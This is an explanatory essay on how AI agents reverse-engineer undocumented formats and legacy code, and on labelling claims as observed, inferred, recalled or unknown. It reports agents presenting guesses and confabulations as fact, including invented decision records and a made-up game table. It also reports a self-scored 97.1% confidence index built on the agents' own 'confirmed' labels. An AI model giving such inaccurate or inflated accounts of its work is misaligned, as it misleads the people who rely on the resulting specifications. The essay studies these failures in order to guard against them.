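# Separating evidence from inference when AI reconstructs undocumented software and file formats

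## How AI agents reconstruct undocumented systems, and where guesses enter

Reverse engineering means studying a finished product to learn how it works without the original plans. In software, the product may be a file format, a program or a whole business system, and often the plans have disappeared or never existed. *Reconstruction* means working out and documenting how such a system behaves from its *artifacts*, the pieces that survive, such as data files, compiled programs, source code and logs. This was slow work for specialists until AI agents recently made it cheap. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) cites results from SRE-Bench, a test that gives models standard tools and unfamiliar programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully solved 4% of the tasks. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.9%, at about $13.50 per program.

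Suppose a car-diagnostics tool saves its recordings in an undocumented format, and an agent has to work out the format from a single file. The agent finds what looks like the car's speed in two places, but one of the readings is 700 km/h. That number is a wheel sensor's reading in revolutions per minute, which the agent guessed was in kilometres per hour. The car's owner would easily spot the mistake, since no road car goes that fast.

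Suppose an agent decoding a car's recordings labels a field "speed, km/h" when it actually holds wheel turns per minute. A correct sensor reading of 700 would then appear as 700 km/h, which is clearly wrong. If the wheel is two metres around, the car is travelling at 84 km/h. The mistake would be much harder to see in a recording of a slow drive. At 12 km/h the same wheel turns 100 times a minute, and 100 km/h is an ordinary speed for a car. The agent read the number from the file but guessed the unit, and the label does not show that the unit was a guess.

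### Formats, programs and agents

A *file format* is an agreement about what the bytes in a file mean. The agreement is needed because the same bytes can be read in different ways. ACCU's *What's in a bit*, a talk for programmers, shows that the eight binary digits 01101100 can represent the number 108, the number 6.75, the letter l or an audio setting. A *specification* is a document that records the agreement, for instance "four bytes, a signed whole number, latitude in ten-millionths of a degree". Programs and business systems also have specifications, which state what the software must do, such as when it must count a payment as late.

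Programmers write *source code*, which is text with names and comments in it. A compiler turns that text into machine instructions, producing a *compiled program*, or binary. This removes the comments and usually many of the names. A *decompiler* produces approximate source code from the instructions. Ghidra, released by the US National Security Agency, is a common one.

*Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) defines an *AI agent* as a large language model given a task and the tools to solve it. For reconstruction, these tools include decompilers, debuggers (which pause a running program and show its memory) and small scripts the agent writes itself.

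### The working loop

In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues describe the agent's work as a three-stage loop. In the Observe stage, the agent runs a tool and collects the output. In the Comprehend stage, it forms or revises a hypothesis about the system. In the Plan stage, it chooses what to do next, and the loop starts again. With a car recording, the agent might list the bytes, notice a pair that rises and falls smoothly, guess that the pair represents speed, and look for an engine value that should move with it.

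Guesses enter in the Comprehend stage and do damage when the agent bases its plans on them. Nishizaka and colleagues gave three agents 24 puzzles, each with a secret string hidden in a compiled program, and then read the logs of the failures. One of the agents ran Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic. Agents repeatedly treated their own intermediate hypotheses as facts. In one puzzle, the program followed the structure of a cipher called XTEA but contained constants that resemble those of other ciphers. Several runs settled on the wrong cipher, and in cases like this the agents tended to explain contrary evidence away. Agents also relied too much on what is usual. One program ran on a modified version of WebAssembly, a standard instruction set, with the instruction codes scrambled. The agents relied on the standard and failed, while human solvers looked up the original source code and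 found where the mapping was located. The puzzle makers had planted many of these traps, so the failure rates do not carry over to a car recording, although the habits probably do.

Agents seem to find it easier to locate things in a program than to work out what they mean. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) scored nine models on 88 similar puzzles by how far each run got through eight stages of the work. On hard puzzles, the agents recovered the program's structure but got stuck on understanding it, and few of the runs succeeded with a larger budget. A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model read the program. When Benkraouda and colleagues gave the models only the descriptions of puzzles from picoCTF, a public collection, the models could reproduce secret strings because they had seen the solutions in training.

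### Three starting points

What an agent has to guess depends on what has survived.

When an agent has only data files, it sees values without names, units or scale factors, and may guess these from what similar devices usually record. It can still learn a good deal from the files. *reverse engineering now and then* describes a test in which three Claude models were given a file containing two photographs in an invented image format, with no specification or hints. Success seemed a long shot, but the models did better than expected. Recordings also tend to contain pieces of known formats. In *Reverse-engineering motorcycle telemetry*, Rebours took 48 hours with Claude to decode the files of a Yamaha data logger, which stores position data as NMEA sentences, a standard text format for navigation devices. No such standard covers the maker's own fields. A file also shows only what happened while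 the device was recording, so if a warning flag stayed at zero throughout, the agent can't determine from the file what the flag warns about.

In other cases, a program survives only as compiled code, which contains all of its behaviour but lacks much of what the programmer knew about it. In *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple*, Leith (2026) asked two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT Sol 5.6, to recover the definitions of messages that an iPhone sends to Apple. The compiled code stores a list of nested messages as a plain array, with no record of the message type, and several integer encodings share one storage type. The agents had to infer such details from indirect evidence elsewhere in the code.

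Across 17 message definitions with 7,788 fields, Claude got the number, type and name right for 86% of the fields and GPT Sol for 75%. Many of the errors were plausible. GPT Sol named two fields "logo" and "logoChecksum" when they hold an attribution's name and web address. For 128 fields, Claude mostly chose a signed integer type where the program used an unsigned one. Like the mistake with the wheel sensor, this one doesn't show while the numbers are small. Both types give the same result until a value passes about two billion, when the signed type produces a negative number.

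Leith concludes that the great majority of the definitions contain substantial errors. Counted by field, however, 12 of Claude's 17 definitions and 14 of GPT Sol's were at least 90% correct. Both are true because an error near the top of a message cuts off everything below it. Such cut-offs account for 730 of Claude's 1,069 wrong fields and 1,725 of GPT Sol's 1,980.

When a program is large, the agent may also leave most of the evidence unread. In *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026), an agent working through programs with hundreds of functions analyzed only 10–15% of the functions. For the rest it wrote stubs, placeholders with little or nothing inside.

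The third situation is source code whose specification no longer exists, which is common in old business systems. The code shows what the system does, but not why, or which parts of the behaviour anyone wanted. *AgentModernize* (2026) uses the term "implicit rules" for requirements found in default values, in error handlers that also act as constraints, and in dependencies between modules. Suppose a billing routine stops applying a discount above 500 orders. That may be company policy or a programmer's patch for a forgotten fault, but the agent is prone to recording it as policy.

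Outright invention seems to be rarer here. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), a model derived requirements from source code and people checked them. Of 114 requirements that the model marked as present in the code, seven (6.1%) were not there. Six of the seven came from student projects and one from Mattermost, a mature chat application. Seven cases are too few to tell whether better code explains the difference or whether the checkers found inventions easier to spot in simple programs.

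### Why the gaps fill so smoothly

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text, which works well for patterns that recur but not for isolated facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show mathematically that, in a simplified setting, a model after this first stage of training gives false answers at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The position of a field in an obscure file format is also an isolated fact, if it appears in the training text at all. But the general form of a specification, with its tables, type names and descriptions, recurs thousands of times. We would therefore expect a model to get the form right even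 when it doesn't know the facts that belong in it.

Later training reduces such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models encourages them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points more on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost *L* points, guessing would raise the average score only when *p* exceeded *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a three-point penalty.

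Readers can seldom tell from the wording of an answer that it is a guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly downloadable models on 142 factual questions, asking each once in full and once with the key reference missing, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the reference was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Across both versions of the questions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Short quiz questions are quite different from a technical specification, but Leith saw something similar after telling both models in his study to write UNRESOLVED, with a reason, rather than guess. Most of the mistakes at individual fields appeared as ordinary, well-formed lines, and only one error made the decoding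 fail when he decoded real iPhone traffic with the results.

A finished specification makes this worse because it omits the history of the work. The agent's log shows that one line followed from a tool's output and that another had no apparent source, but the specification presents both as rows in a table, even though they deserve different levels of trust. *Between the Commits* (2026) checked what Claude wrote while it was building an analysis tool for Leith's project. Claude's statements were accurate 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, 89.3% when it diagnosed the cause of a problem and 79.4% when it proposed a design fix. A reader who has only the finished statements does not know which rate applies to each.

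### Claims, evidence and gaps

A *claim* is one checkable statement in a specification, small enough to be right or wrong on its own. "These two bytes come from the wheel sensor" and "the unit is km/h" are separate claims. In the car example, only the claim about the unit was wrong.

*Evidence* is what an artifact shows that bears on a claim, and an *inference* is a step from that evidence to something the artifact does not state. In *Reverse engineering River Raid with Claude, Ghidra, and MCP*, Strzaliński gave Claude an old game with the file name removed. The code contained hardware addresses, and from this evidence Claude correctly inferred that the game ran on an 8-bit Atari computer. It then inferred just as confidently from patterns in the code that the game was Centipede, but it was actually River Raid.

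A *gap* is a question that the specification should answer but that nothing found so far answers. *Reverse Engineering with Claude* (2026) describes the reconstruction of Masquerade, a 1983 adventure game for the Apple II. Claude's notes on the game lacked part of the table of objects and characters. When the author asked for a JavaScript version anyway, Claude made up the missing part. The result looked fine until a player entered the room where the old book should have been and it wasn't there. Days of automated comparison with the original failed to fix the new version. The author then had Claude repeatedly look for gaps and fill them from the machine code before writing a second version, which worked.

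A *confabulation* is a plausible detail that a model produces without support and states as fact. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a research session in which Claude Fable 5 made up a description of what a script did and presented it alongside accurate tables of measurements, in the same tone. Unlike a wrong inference such as Centipede, a confabulation has no reasoning steps that someone can retrace. A writer can distinguish these kinds of claims by labeling each one as observed, documented, tested, inferred, recalled or unknown.

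### Who pays for a wrong specification

Migration teams rebuild an old system from its recovered specification and then switch the old one off. If the specification contains an invented rule, the new system will follow it, and nobody will be able to check the rule against the old system. Archives have the same problem over a longer period. Someone who opens a decoded car recording in thirty years may have neither the car nor the diagnostic tool, and will have to trust that the unit of measurement is right.

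No one can count on a later reader to check the AI's work, either. Rick Brewster, who created the image editor Paint.NET, had Claude reverse-engineer and rewrite Direct2D, a Microsoft graphics component. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Brewster as saying that nobody has thoroughly reviewed the 180,000 lines of code and that one person could not.

The next reader of a reconstructed specification may well be another agent. *From Code to Requirements* (2026) recovers business rules from company software so that design, development, testing and deployment agents can build on one specification. Mistakes in such a document spread as agents copy them, and tests offer little protection, because a testing agent that takes its expected results from the same specification will pass the code that contains the error.

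## What surviving files, programs and documents can establish

A source is good or bad evidence only for a particular question, which may concern behaviour, names, intentions or reasons. For the billing program that stops giving a discount above 500 orders, someone writing a specification might ask exactly what the program does at 500 orders and at 501, what the programmers called the limit, whether the company intended to exclude its largest customers, and why it chose 500. Running the program answers the first question within a minute but doesn't help with the last.

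### Raw bytes

A data file shows which values it holds and where they are. Comparing many files can also establish some of the format's structure. If one number equals the count of records after it in hundreds of files of different lengths, that number is a record count. The files can only suggest what other values mean, as with the wheel sensor's 700.

Models working from samples alone tend to find structure that isn't there. In *SEMPRE*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave an OpenAI model 179 network messages in four formats and asked it to divide them into fields. They scored it from 0 to 1, deducting for both missed and invented fields. It scored 0.69 on the simplest format and below 0.50 on the other three, often inventing fields or labelling them differently from one message to the next. Two of the formats, FTP and DNS, have had public specifications for decades.

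The program that reads the messages is much stronger evidence. If it combines two bytes into one number and uses that number to set how much it reads next, those bytes are almost certainly a length. Xu and colleagues built a system that tracks how a program handles each byte and passes the results to a model. It averaged 0.76 on a broader set of formats. The two scores come from different tests, and the system does more than track bytes, so the tracking may not account for all of the improvement.

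### Source code and compiled programs

Source code is the fullest evidence of behaviour, provided that it is the version that actually ran, because it covers cases that nobody has tried. It also shows what the programmers called things, but those names may be wrong, and a wrong name can survive into the reconstruction. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) took a small simulation in which objects repel each other, renamed the force "attraction" and scrambled the code. Claude Opus 4.6 kept the false name in all 12 runs of one test, even when the prompt told it to check each name against the mathematics. In 15 of 17 runs, it kept at least one false name in the code while its comments correctly described what the code did. The study covers only two programs, and Guzmán Lorenzo scored the comments knowing which names were false. *Do Machines Struggle Where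 Humans Do?* (2026) also found that misleading names led to more high-confidence errors.

Comments need similar caution. In *Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization* (Diggs, Doyle et al., 2024), experienced mainframe programmers rated the original developers' comments in an assembly-language program. They gave the comments an average of 7.31 out of 10 for truthfulness, but agreed poorly with one another.

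Models rarely recover the names that compilation removes. In *REBENCH* (2026), the best models scored between 0.05 and 0.10 out of 1 at recovering function names from machine instructions for common desktop processors, and close to zero on real device firmware. Koller and Schmidt (2026) point out in *REFORGE* that different source programs can compile to the same binary, so the binary may not determine a unique original. Even rebuilt source code that compiles to an identical binary can have the wrong names.

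Losing the names also makes a program's purpose harder to see. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the code of a Minesweeper game, and it recognised the game. When they replaced only the names, it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid and never mentioned Minesweeper.

### A running program

Running a program shows what it does with the inputs someone tries. It only suggests what the program does with other inputs, and the untried paths are easy to forget. In *Black box reverse engineering*, the software consultancy Thoughtworks had an agent explore Odoo, an open-source business system, by clicking through the screens for creating a sales opportunity. The first pass produced a single straight path, which the team found suspiciously simple. They then told the agent to try every action on every screen and ran it several times. Each run found slightly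 different branches. Such runs don't show how many branches remain, and they might never reveal a rule that applies only at the end of the financial year.

### Manuals and other documents

Documents from the time are the best evidence of what people wanted and why, but weaker evidence of what the program does. *DocPrism* (2025) found that documentation contradicted the code in at least 11% of the documented functions it examined, all from maintained projects. In 30% of those cases, the documentation described a feature that the code didn't have. Contradictions are still useful in reconstruction because they may reveal a fault in the program, a later change or a feature the developers planned but never built.

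Agents often act on outdated documents without checking them. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied a project whose instructions for agents named a test folder that had since moved. In 78 of 80 runs, the agent used the old location. The agents recovered because the folder was visibly missing, but none corrected the instructions. When a system no longer runs, relying on an outdated manual may not produce a visible error.

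The reasons for a change to a program are often recorded outside the code and the short message that the programmer attaches to the change. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, traced the reasons for 63 changes to five open-source Java projects. The messages mostly gave the goal of a change. The need behind it and the alternatives to it appeared more often in bug reports and in discussions of proposed changes. In OkHttp, a networking library, one message read "Dropping ALPN support". ALPN is a way for two computers to agree on a protocol. A comment in the code mentioned a bug in Android 4.4. The bug reports explained how the feature could crash programs, and one of them listed the workarounds developers had considered. An archive that keeps the code but discards the bug reports loses those details.

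### Testimony

When no such documents survive, people who built or used the system may be the only ones left who can explain why it works as it does. They can also settle how an office used the program in practice, which may differ from the intended use. But they forget, and they may describe a habit or workaround as though the program enforced it. *Virtual Laboratories*, an essay on scientific software, argues that even the programmers who wrote old code would have forgotten the answers to most questions about it. Thoughtworks' *Escaping the legacy black hole with AI/works* adds that experts "routinely overlook" rules and dependencies that the database shows, though the consultancy wrote the paper to promote its own product. Testimony about the program's behaviour therefore needs checking against the program itself where possible.

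### Similar systems and the model's memory

Similar systems are useful for deciding what to look for, but conclusions about the system being studied need confirmation from its own artifacts. Xu and colleagues describe an older tool, BinPRE, whose rules for spotting file names came from experts' knowledge of well-documented formats. The rules excluded names containing a slash, so BinPRE missed the file name "pxelinux.cfg/C0" in a message whose format allows slashes.

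A model's memory is weaker evidence still, because it blends many systems and comes with no reference. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) gives an example with a short Java program containing a method called `binomialCoefficient`. Asked what the program would print, the model applied the textbook formula rather than tracing the code. This gave the right answer because the program was correct. If the code had contained a mistake, the same shortcut would have given the output of a correct program, and little in the answer would have shown that it came from the formula.

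The table ranks the sources for each question.

| Question | Best evidence | Next best | Suggestion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | The running program for inputs tried; its code for the rest | Data files, for the values they contain | Manuals, testimony, similar systems, model memory |
| What did its makers call the parts? | Source code, database tables, documents from the time | Screen labels, testimony | Compiled code without names, similar systems, model memory |
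| What did they intend it to do? | Requirements and contracts from the time | Testimony, tests that the developers wrote | Code, the running program, model memory |
| Why did they build it that way? | Decision records, bug reports and discussions from the time | Testimony | Code, similar systems, model memory |

### Behaviour is not intention

Code ranks low as evidence of what programmers intended because programs contain faults. In *Seeking Specifications*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025) tested how a model handles faulty code by asking DeepSeek-R1 to write formal specifications for 50 small C programs. Such specifications state in a logical language what a program requires and guarantees. Each program came in four versions: the original, one with a subtle bug, one with placeholder function names, and one with both changes. Three attempts per version produced nearly 600 specifications.

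DeepSeek-R1 identified the program's purpose almost every time. It failed in three cases, all in code with placeholder names and a bug that made it look like a different sensible program. When the function names were intact, it also detected the bug in 110 of 150 runs.

One program was supposed to check whether a word reads the same backwards, but it started comparing one position past the last letter, so it would reject even "aba". DeepSeek-R1 noticed the bug but still specified the faulty behaviour, because it decided that it had to describe the code as given. It did the same in every reasoning trace that Granberry and colleagues examined for this question. When they changed the prompt to say that the code might contain bugs and ask for the intended behaviour, the specifications moved closer to that behaviour. The paper's introduction describes the opposite default, but the reasoning quoted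 in the paper supports this account. A sentence in the prompt can therefore determine whether a specification describes what the program does or what it was meant to do, and someone who sees only the specification may not know which.

The model's success at guessing intentions probably doesn't extend to business rules, because no textbook explains why one company stopped a discount at 500 orders. Thirty of the 50 programs were student exercises or famous algorithms, whose purpose a model can know from training. When Le and colleagues removed names from code, GPT-4o's score for summarising programming-contest solutions fell only from 73.4 to 70.1, but its score on code resembling ordinary applications fell from 87.3 to 58.7.

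Tests that a model writes from existing code have the same weakness. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects and had a model write tests for the faulty versions. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault: they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. The method made this result more likely, because the model revised each test until the test passed on the faulty code or the model ran out of attempts. However, common test generators work in much the same way.

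Starting from documents can help AI avoid mistaking a program's bugs for its intended behaviour. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) gave five models written requirements without any code, and the results the models expected matched the requirements more closely than they matched the program. This was a pilot with ten bugs, and Ma wrote the requirements by hand from the fixes for those bugs. Real requirements from decades ago are likely to be vaguer.

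### What came back in the Brownfield experiment

Programmers call work on an existing system "brownfield" development. *Brownfield Experiment 1a* tested how much documentation a model could recover from code in a case where the experimenters could compare the result with the original. They used Bausteinsicht, a Go program of about 13,000 lines that keeps a text description of a software design in sync with diagrams of it. They deleted its documentation, 47 files with about 13,800 lines, and gave the rest of the project to Claude in a fresh session. In the prompt, they barred Claude from reading the project's change history. They also told it to prefer "I don't know" to a plausible guess and to list whatever it couldn't determine as an open question.

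Claude recovered the behaviour and the data models well, sometimes in more detail than the original. It wrote 21 functional requirements, compared with 7 in the original. It also produced a table of the possible cases for merging conflicting changes, which the original explained in prose, and a list of 12 unusual cases. It documented six security mechanisms that were missing from the original requirements because the program had grown since those requirements were written.

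Claude did not recover most of the reasons for the project's decisions. The original recorded five decisions, including the choice of Go over Python and Kotlin and the rejection of a feature for exporting sequence diagrams. Claude wrote six decision records, only one of which covered the same topic as an original. It also filled in tables comparing the options, some of which differed from those the project had weighed. These were confabulations, even though Claude had been instructed not to guess.

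Claude also missed priorities and plans. The original ranked three quality goals, with ease of learning first, whereas Claude listed six without that ranking. It didn't mention a feature for zooming into diagrams that the developers had planned but never finished. It found the speed tests but not the time limits, such as starting in under 10 milliseconds, because nobody had put those limits in the code.

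The experiment covered only one project, one model and one run. A model had also written the original documentation, so the experiment compared two generated texts. The project still contained its README file, about 400 tests and numbered security codes, which gave Claude explanations that a real legacy system might lack. The experimenters judged the results by hand as good, partial or poor and did not count false statements. They reported 33 open questions but sorted 39 into categories, and their percentages fit a total of 39.

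These problems cast more doubt on what Claude recovered than on what it missed. Tidy code and leftover explanations should make recovery easier than usual, but Claude still didn't recover the rejected options.

People could supply some of what was missing. *Socratic Code Theory Recovery* (Müller, 2026) reports a later round with the same project, scored on 30 facts from the original documentation. Claude first listed its open questions, the team answered 11 of them, and Claude then wrote the documentation from the code and the answers. This version scored 22. Two other procedures scored 17.5 and 18.5 with the same answers, but each procedure was run only once, so the differences may be chance. All three versions included all four speed limits because the team had supplied them, which is clearer evidence of what testimony adds.

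### When two sources agree

Agreement between sources strengthens a claim only if the sources are independent, meaning that a mistake in one would not cause the same mistake in the other. Suppose two sources are each wrong about a rule one time in ten. Both will be wrong one time in a hundred if they are independent, but one time in ten if the second copies the first.

*From Black Box to Blueprint* (Palanisamy and Thiagarajan, 2025) describes a Thoughtworks pilot that relied on this kind of agreement. The client's system had nearly 350 screens, more than 650 database tables and 45 compiled libraries whose source code was gone. According to an InfoQ interview with Palanisamy and Thiagarajan, also titled *From Black Box to Blueprint*, five people spent about two weeks on one of the system's 24 business areas, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the interview, the size figures refer to that one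 area, but in the consultants' own account they refer to the whole system.

The team examined the screens, recorded some of the database changes that followed users' actions, and had the model summarise the compiled code. They required at least two independent sources to confirm each hypothesis. For one task, they found a table name in the text inside a library and traced it to the function that queried the table. They then followed the chain of calls upwards, which narrowed more than 4,000 functions to about 40. To confirm where the task began, they checked that the starting function's parameters matched those of the "submit" command in the web page. If they had misread the machine code, the parameters would be unlikely to match those in a separate file.

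The team also lost that independence at one point, when they inadvertently told the model what they were looking for and its readings of the code began to shift towards it. They had to start again with a model that hadn't seen the expected answer. Two summaries of one program can similarly share a mistake if both rely on the same faulty decompiler output, and a user who learned a system from its manual can repeat the manual's mistakes.

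Users and administrators confirmed the finished specification, but the consultants report no error count. The client then hired another firm, so the consultants never tried the method on the full system.

Sources can be independent for one question and not for another. A screen and a database log can together establish that the billing program stops the discount after 500 orders, but not that the company intended this, because a programming mistake would show up in both. To establish intent, the second source has to come from outside the program, such as a price list or a customer contract from the same year.

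## Labelling each claim in the specification

Readers of a specification won't know which statements are well supported unless the writer, who has weighed the sources, marks them. To do this, the writer can split the text into claims, give each claim a status label, cite where its support can be found, and note what finding would change the label.

| Label | When to use it | What to give as the source |
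|---|---|---|
| Observed | Someone read it directly from an artifact | The file and the position in it |
| Documented | A surviving document, or a person who knew the system, states it | The document and page, or the person and date |
| Tested | It made a prediction that could have failed and didn't | The record of the test |
| Inferred | It follows from other claims by reasoning, and nobody has tested it | The claims it rests on |
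| Recalled | The model supplied it from training or by analogy with other systems | None, apart from the similar system if the model can name one |
| Unknown | The material doesn't answer the question | The places where someone looked |

### A 16-byte header

Here is an invented example. An agent has 400 recordings from a discontinued weather station but no manual or software. Every file starts with a 16-byte header. Bytes 0–3 are always the letters WREC. Bytes 4–7, read as a whole number, equal the size of the file minus 16. Bytes 8–9 always hold the number 2, bytes 10–13 look like a date, and bytes 14–15 are always zero. The agent writes:

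> Each file begins with a 16-byte header. Bytes 0–3 hold the signature WREC, which identifies the format. Bytes 4–7 give the length of the data after the header. Bytes 8–9 give the format version, currently 2. Bytes 10–13 give the date of the recording. Bytes 14–15 are reserved and must be zero.

This reads like the specification of a real format. However, the files don't show that the version number changes over time, as "currently" implies, or that a program would reject a file with other values there, as "must" implies.

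The sentence about bytes 8–9 contains two claims. The claim that the number is 2 in all 400 files is observed, since anyone with the files can check it. The claim that 2 is a version number is recalled, because it comes from the agent's knowledge that many formats put a version near the start. If the station had two sensors, the number could equally be a sensor count, and all the files would look the same.

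A claim labelled as observed must cover only what someone observed, such as "Bytes 8–9 are 2 in all 400 files". The claim "Bytes 8–9 are always 2" is an inference because it also covers files that nobody has seen.

The length is a much better guess than the version. A number that matches the size of 400 different files almost certainly describes something about the data. But if every surviving file contains only one recording, the number might be the length of just the first recording in a file. A program built on the wrong reading would fail on the first file with two recordings. The claim is therefore labelled as inferred, although it is probably right.

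To read bytes 10–13 as a date, the agent has to choose a unit and a starting point. If the number counts seconds from the start of 1970, as on Unix computers, the dates run from March 2009 to October 2011. Counting from 2000 would put them around 2040, and counting from 1904, as early Macintosh computers did, would put them in the 1940s. The agent picks 1970 because it gives plausible dates. That is some evidence for the choice, but the claim is still labelled inferred because an agent that tries enough units and starting points can make many numbers look like dates. The event the date refers to is labelled unknown, because the files don't show whether it is the start of a recording, its end or the moment when someone copied it.

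The agent draws on its knowledge of other formats to guess both the date and the version, so labelling each guess as inferred or recalled takes some care. It helps to check whether the artifacts support the guess over the alternatives. Values that decode to a narrow range of sensible dates are some evidence that the field is a date, but a value of 2 fits a count of sensors as well as it fits a version.

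"Reserved" means the makers set the bytes aside for later use. But the bytes would also be zero if they held a fault warning and no fault ever occurred, so their purpose is unknown.

With labels, the description becomes:

> In all 400 files, bytes 0–3 hold the letters WREC (observed). Programs may use them to recognise the format (recalled). Bytes 4–7 equal the file size minus 16 (observed) and probably give the length of the data after the header (inferred). Bytes 8–9 hold the number 2 (observed), which may be a format version (recalled). Bytes 10–13, read as seconds since the start of 1970, fall between March 2009 and October 2011 (observed) and are probably a date (inferred). What happened on that date is unknown. Bytes 14–15 are zero (observed), and their purpose is unknown.

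The passage now has eleven claims, of which five are observed, two inferred, two recalled and two unknown. None is documented or tested yet. A machine-readable version can also hold the details that would clutter the prose. Three of the eleven records might look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "id": "H3",
    "claim": "Bytes 4-7 equal the file size minus 16 in all 400 files.",
    "status": "observed",
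    "source": "files 001-400, offset 4, 4 bytes, lowest byte first",
    "rests_on": [],
    "would_change": "A second reading that finds a mismatch in any file."
  },
  {
    "id": "H4",
    "claim": "Bytes 4-7 give the length of all data after the header.",
    "status": "inferred",
    "source": null,
    "rests_on": ["H3"],
    "would_change": "A file with two recordings. Tested if the number covers both; wrong if it covers only the first."
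  },
  {
    "id": "H6",
    "claim": "Bytes 8-9 give the format version.",
    "status": "recalled",
    "source": null,
    "rests_on": ["H5"],
    "would_change": "A manual that names the field, or a file from a station with three sensors that holds a 3."
  }
]
```

A script can use the positions in these records to recheck every observed claim against the files in seconds. If a claim turns out to be wrong, the "rests_on" entries show which other labels to review. The last entry, the finding that would change the label, takes the most thought. If the writer can't think of one, the claim may be too vague to use.

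### Reversa and the 97.1% index

*Reversa* (Macedo and Costa, 2026) describes a tool that has agents label their claims in a similar way. The tool installs instructions in coding agents such as Claude Code or Codex and divides the work into roles. One agent surveys the old program. Others analyse its modules, extract business rules and describe its architecture. A writer produces the specifications, and a reviewer checks them.

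The agents sort what they find into three classes. A *confirmed* claim has direct evidence in the code or another artifact that someone can check. An *inferred* claim rests on weaker signs, such as names, recurring patterns or the structure of the program. A *gap* is something that the agents couldn't determine safely and that a person needs to settle. The writer has to attach evidence to its claims and leave out any line without enough support. The reviewer rereads the specifications, checks fragile claims against the code, reclassifies them where necessary and collects questions for the user in a separate file.

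Splitting the roles gives a second chance to catch a mistake, but the instructions have two weaknesses. When the writer leaves a line out, the reader can't tell whether anyone looked into the matter. Recording the gap would show that someone did. A reviewer who focuses on fragile claims may also miss the most important errors, because a false claim marked as confirmed may not look fragile. In Leith's study of iPhone messages, most of the wrong fields were ordinary, well-formed lines.

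Macedo and Costa tried Reversa on a small cash-machine program written in COBOL, an old business language, which they were rewriting in Go. It was a teaching project that no bank used, and it had no automated tests. Between 4 and 7 May 2026, the agents produced 517 claims about it. They marked 490 as confirmed, 24 as inferred and 3 as gaps. Macedo and Costa then calculated a confidence index, in which a confirmed claim counts as 1, an inferred claim as one half and a gap as 0:

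(490 × 1 + 24 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 517 = 502 / 517 ≈ 97.1%

The 97.1% index doesn't measure the share of claims that are correct. Every number in the formula comes from labels that the agents gave their own work, and nobody outside the project checked the claims. If 49 of the 490 confirmed claims were false, the index would still be 97.1%. Macedo and Costa warn against treating it as factual precision.

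The weight of one half is also a convention, not a measurement of how many inferred claims were true. The index would be 94.8% if inferred claims counted for nothing and 99.4% if they counted fully. It is high either way because the agents marked almost everything as confirmed.

An index like this can also rise when the labelling gets worse. If observed claims counted as confirmed and recalled claims as inferred, the eleven claims in the weather-station header would score (5 + 4 × 0.5) / 11, or 64%. An agent that wrongly labelled the four recalled claims as confirmed would score (5 + 4) / 11, or 82%. Splitting easy claims more finely would also raise the score. If each letter of WREC had its own claim, the header would score 71%, though nobody would have learned anything new. In the cash-machine study, the small keyboard-reading module accounts for 94 claims and the menu for 33, so the total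 depends partly on how finely the agents divided each module.

To measure accuracy, someone who didn't work on the specification would have to draw a random sample of claims and check them against the program. Macedo and Costa include a measure of this kind in their plan for evaluating Reversa, but they hadn't yet carried it out.

The project's list of gaps is more informative than the index. Besides the three gaps among the claims, the project recorded ten open problems, three of them critical. People resolved the three critical problems and two moderate ones by making documented decisions. Three less serious problems stayed open, and the other two concerned parts the team left out of the rewrite.

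A decision may not fill a gap in the account of the old system. Someone can decide how the new cash machine should handle a failed withdrawal without knowing what the old one did. The decision then belongs in the design of the new program, and the claim about the old program stays unknown. If the person remembers how the old program behaved, the claim becomes documented.

A "confirmed" label also doesn't mean that anyone tried the behaviour in a running program. The agents wrote 53 scenarios for comparing the old program with the new one, but the team hadn't finished that comparison when the paper appeared.

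### What editors, biologists and intelligence analysts do

Other fields have had to separate evidence from guesses for much longer. When part of an inscription has broken off, an editor can often work out the missing letters. Under the Leiden conventions, which scholars have used since the 1930s, the editor prints those letters in square brackets. *Editorial restoration* (Tupman and Bodard, 2026) gives the example "[In]comparabilis", where the stone preserves all but the first two letters.

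The conventions also cover text that the editor can't restore or can't understand. IRT2009's *Epigraphic Conventions*, the key to an online edition of inscriptions from Roman Libya, has one sign for a known number of lost characters and another for an unknown number. Capital letters mark text that the editor can read clearly but can't interpret. Bytes 14–15 of the weather-station header are like this, because the zeros are readable but nobody knows what they are for.

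For digital editions, scholars use tags from the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), a shared standard for marking up texts. The editor puts restored letters in a "supplied" tag and gives the reason, such as "lost". A companion entry, Tupman's *Editorial restoration* (2026), covers doubtful restorations, which also get a mark for low certainty. Readers see this as a question mark, as in "Bon[ifatius?]".

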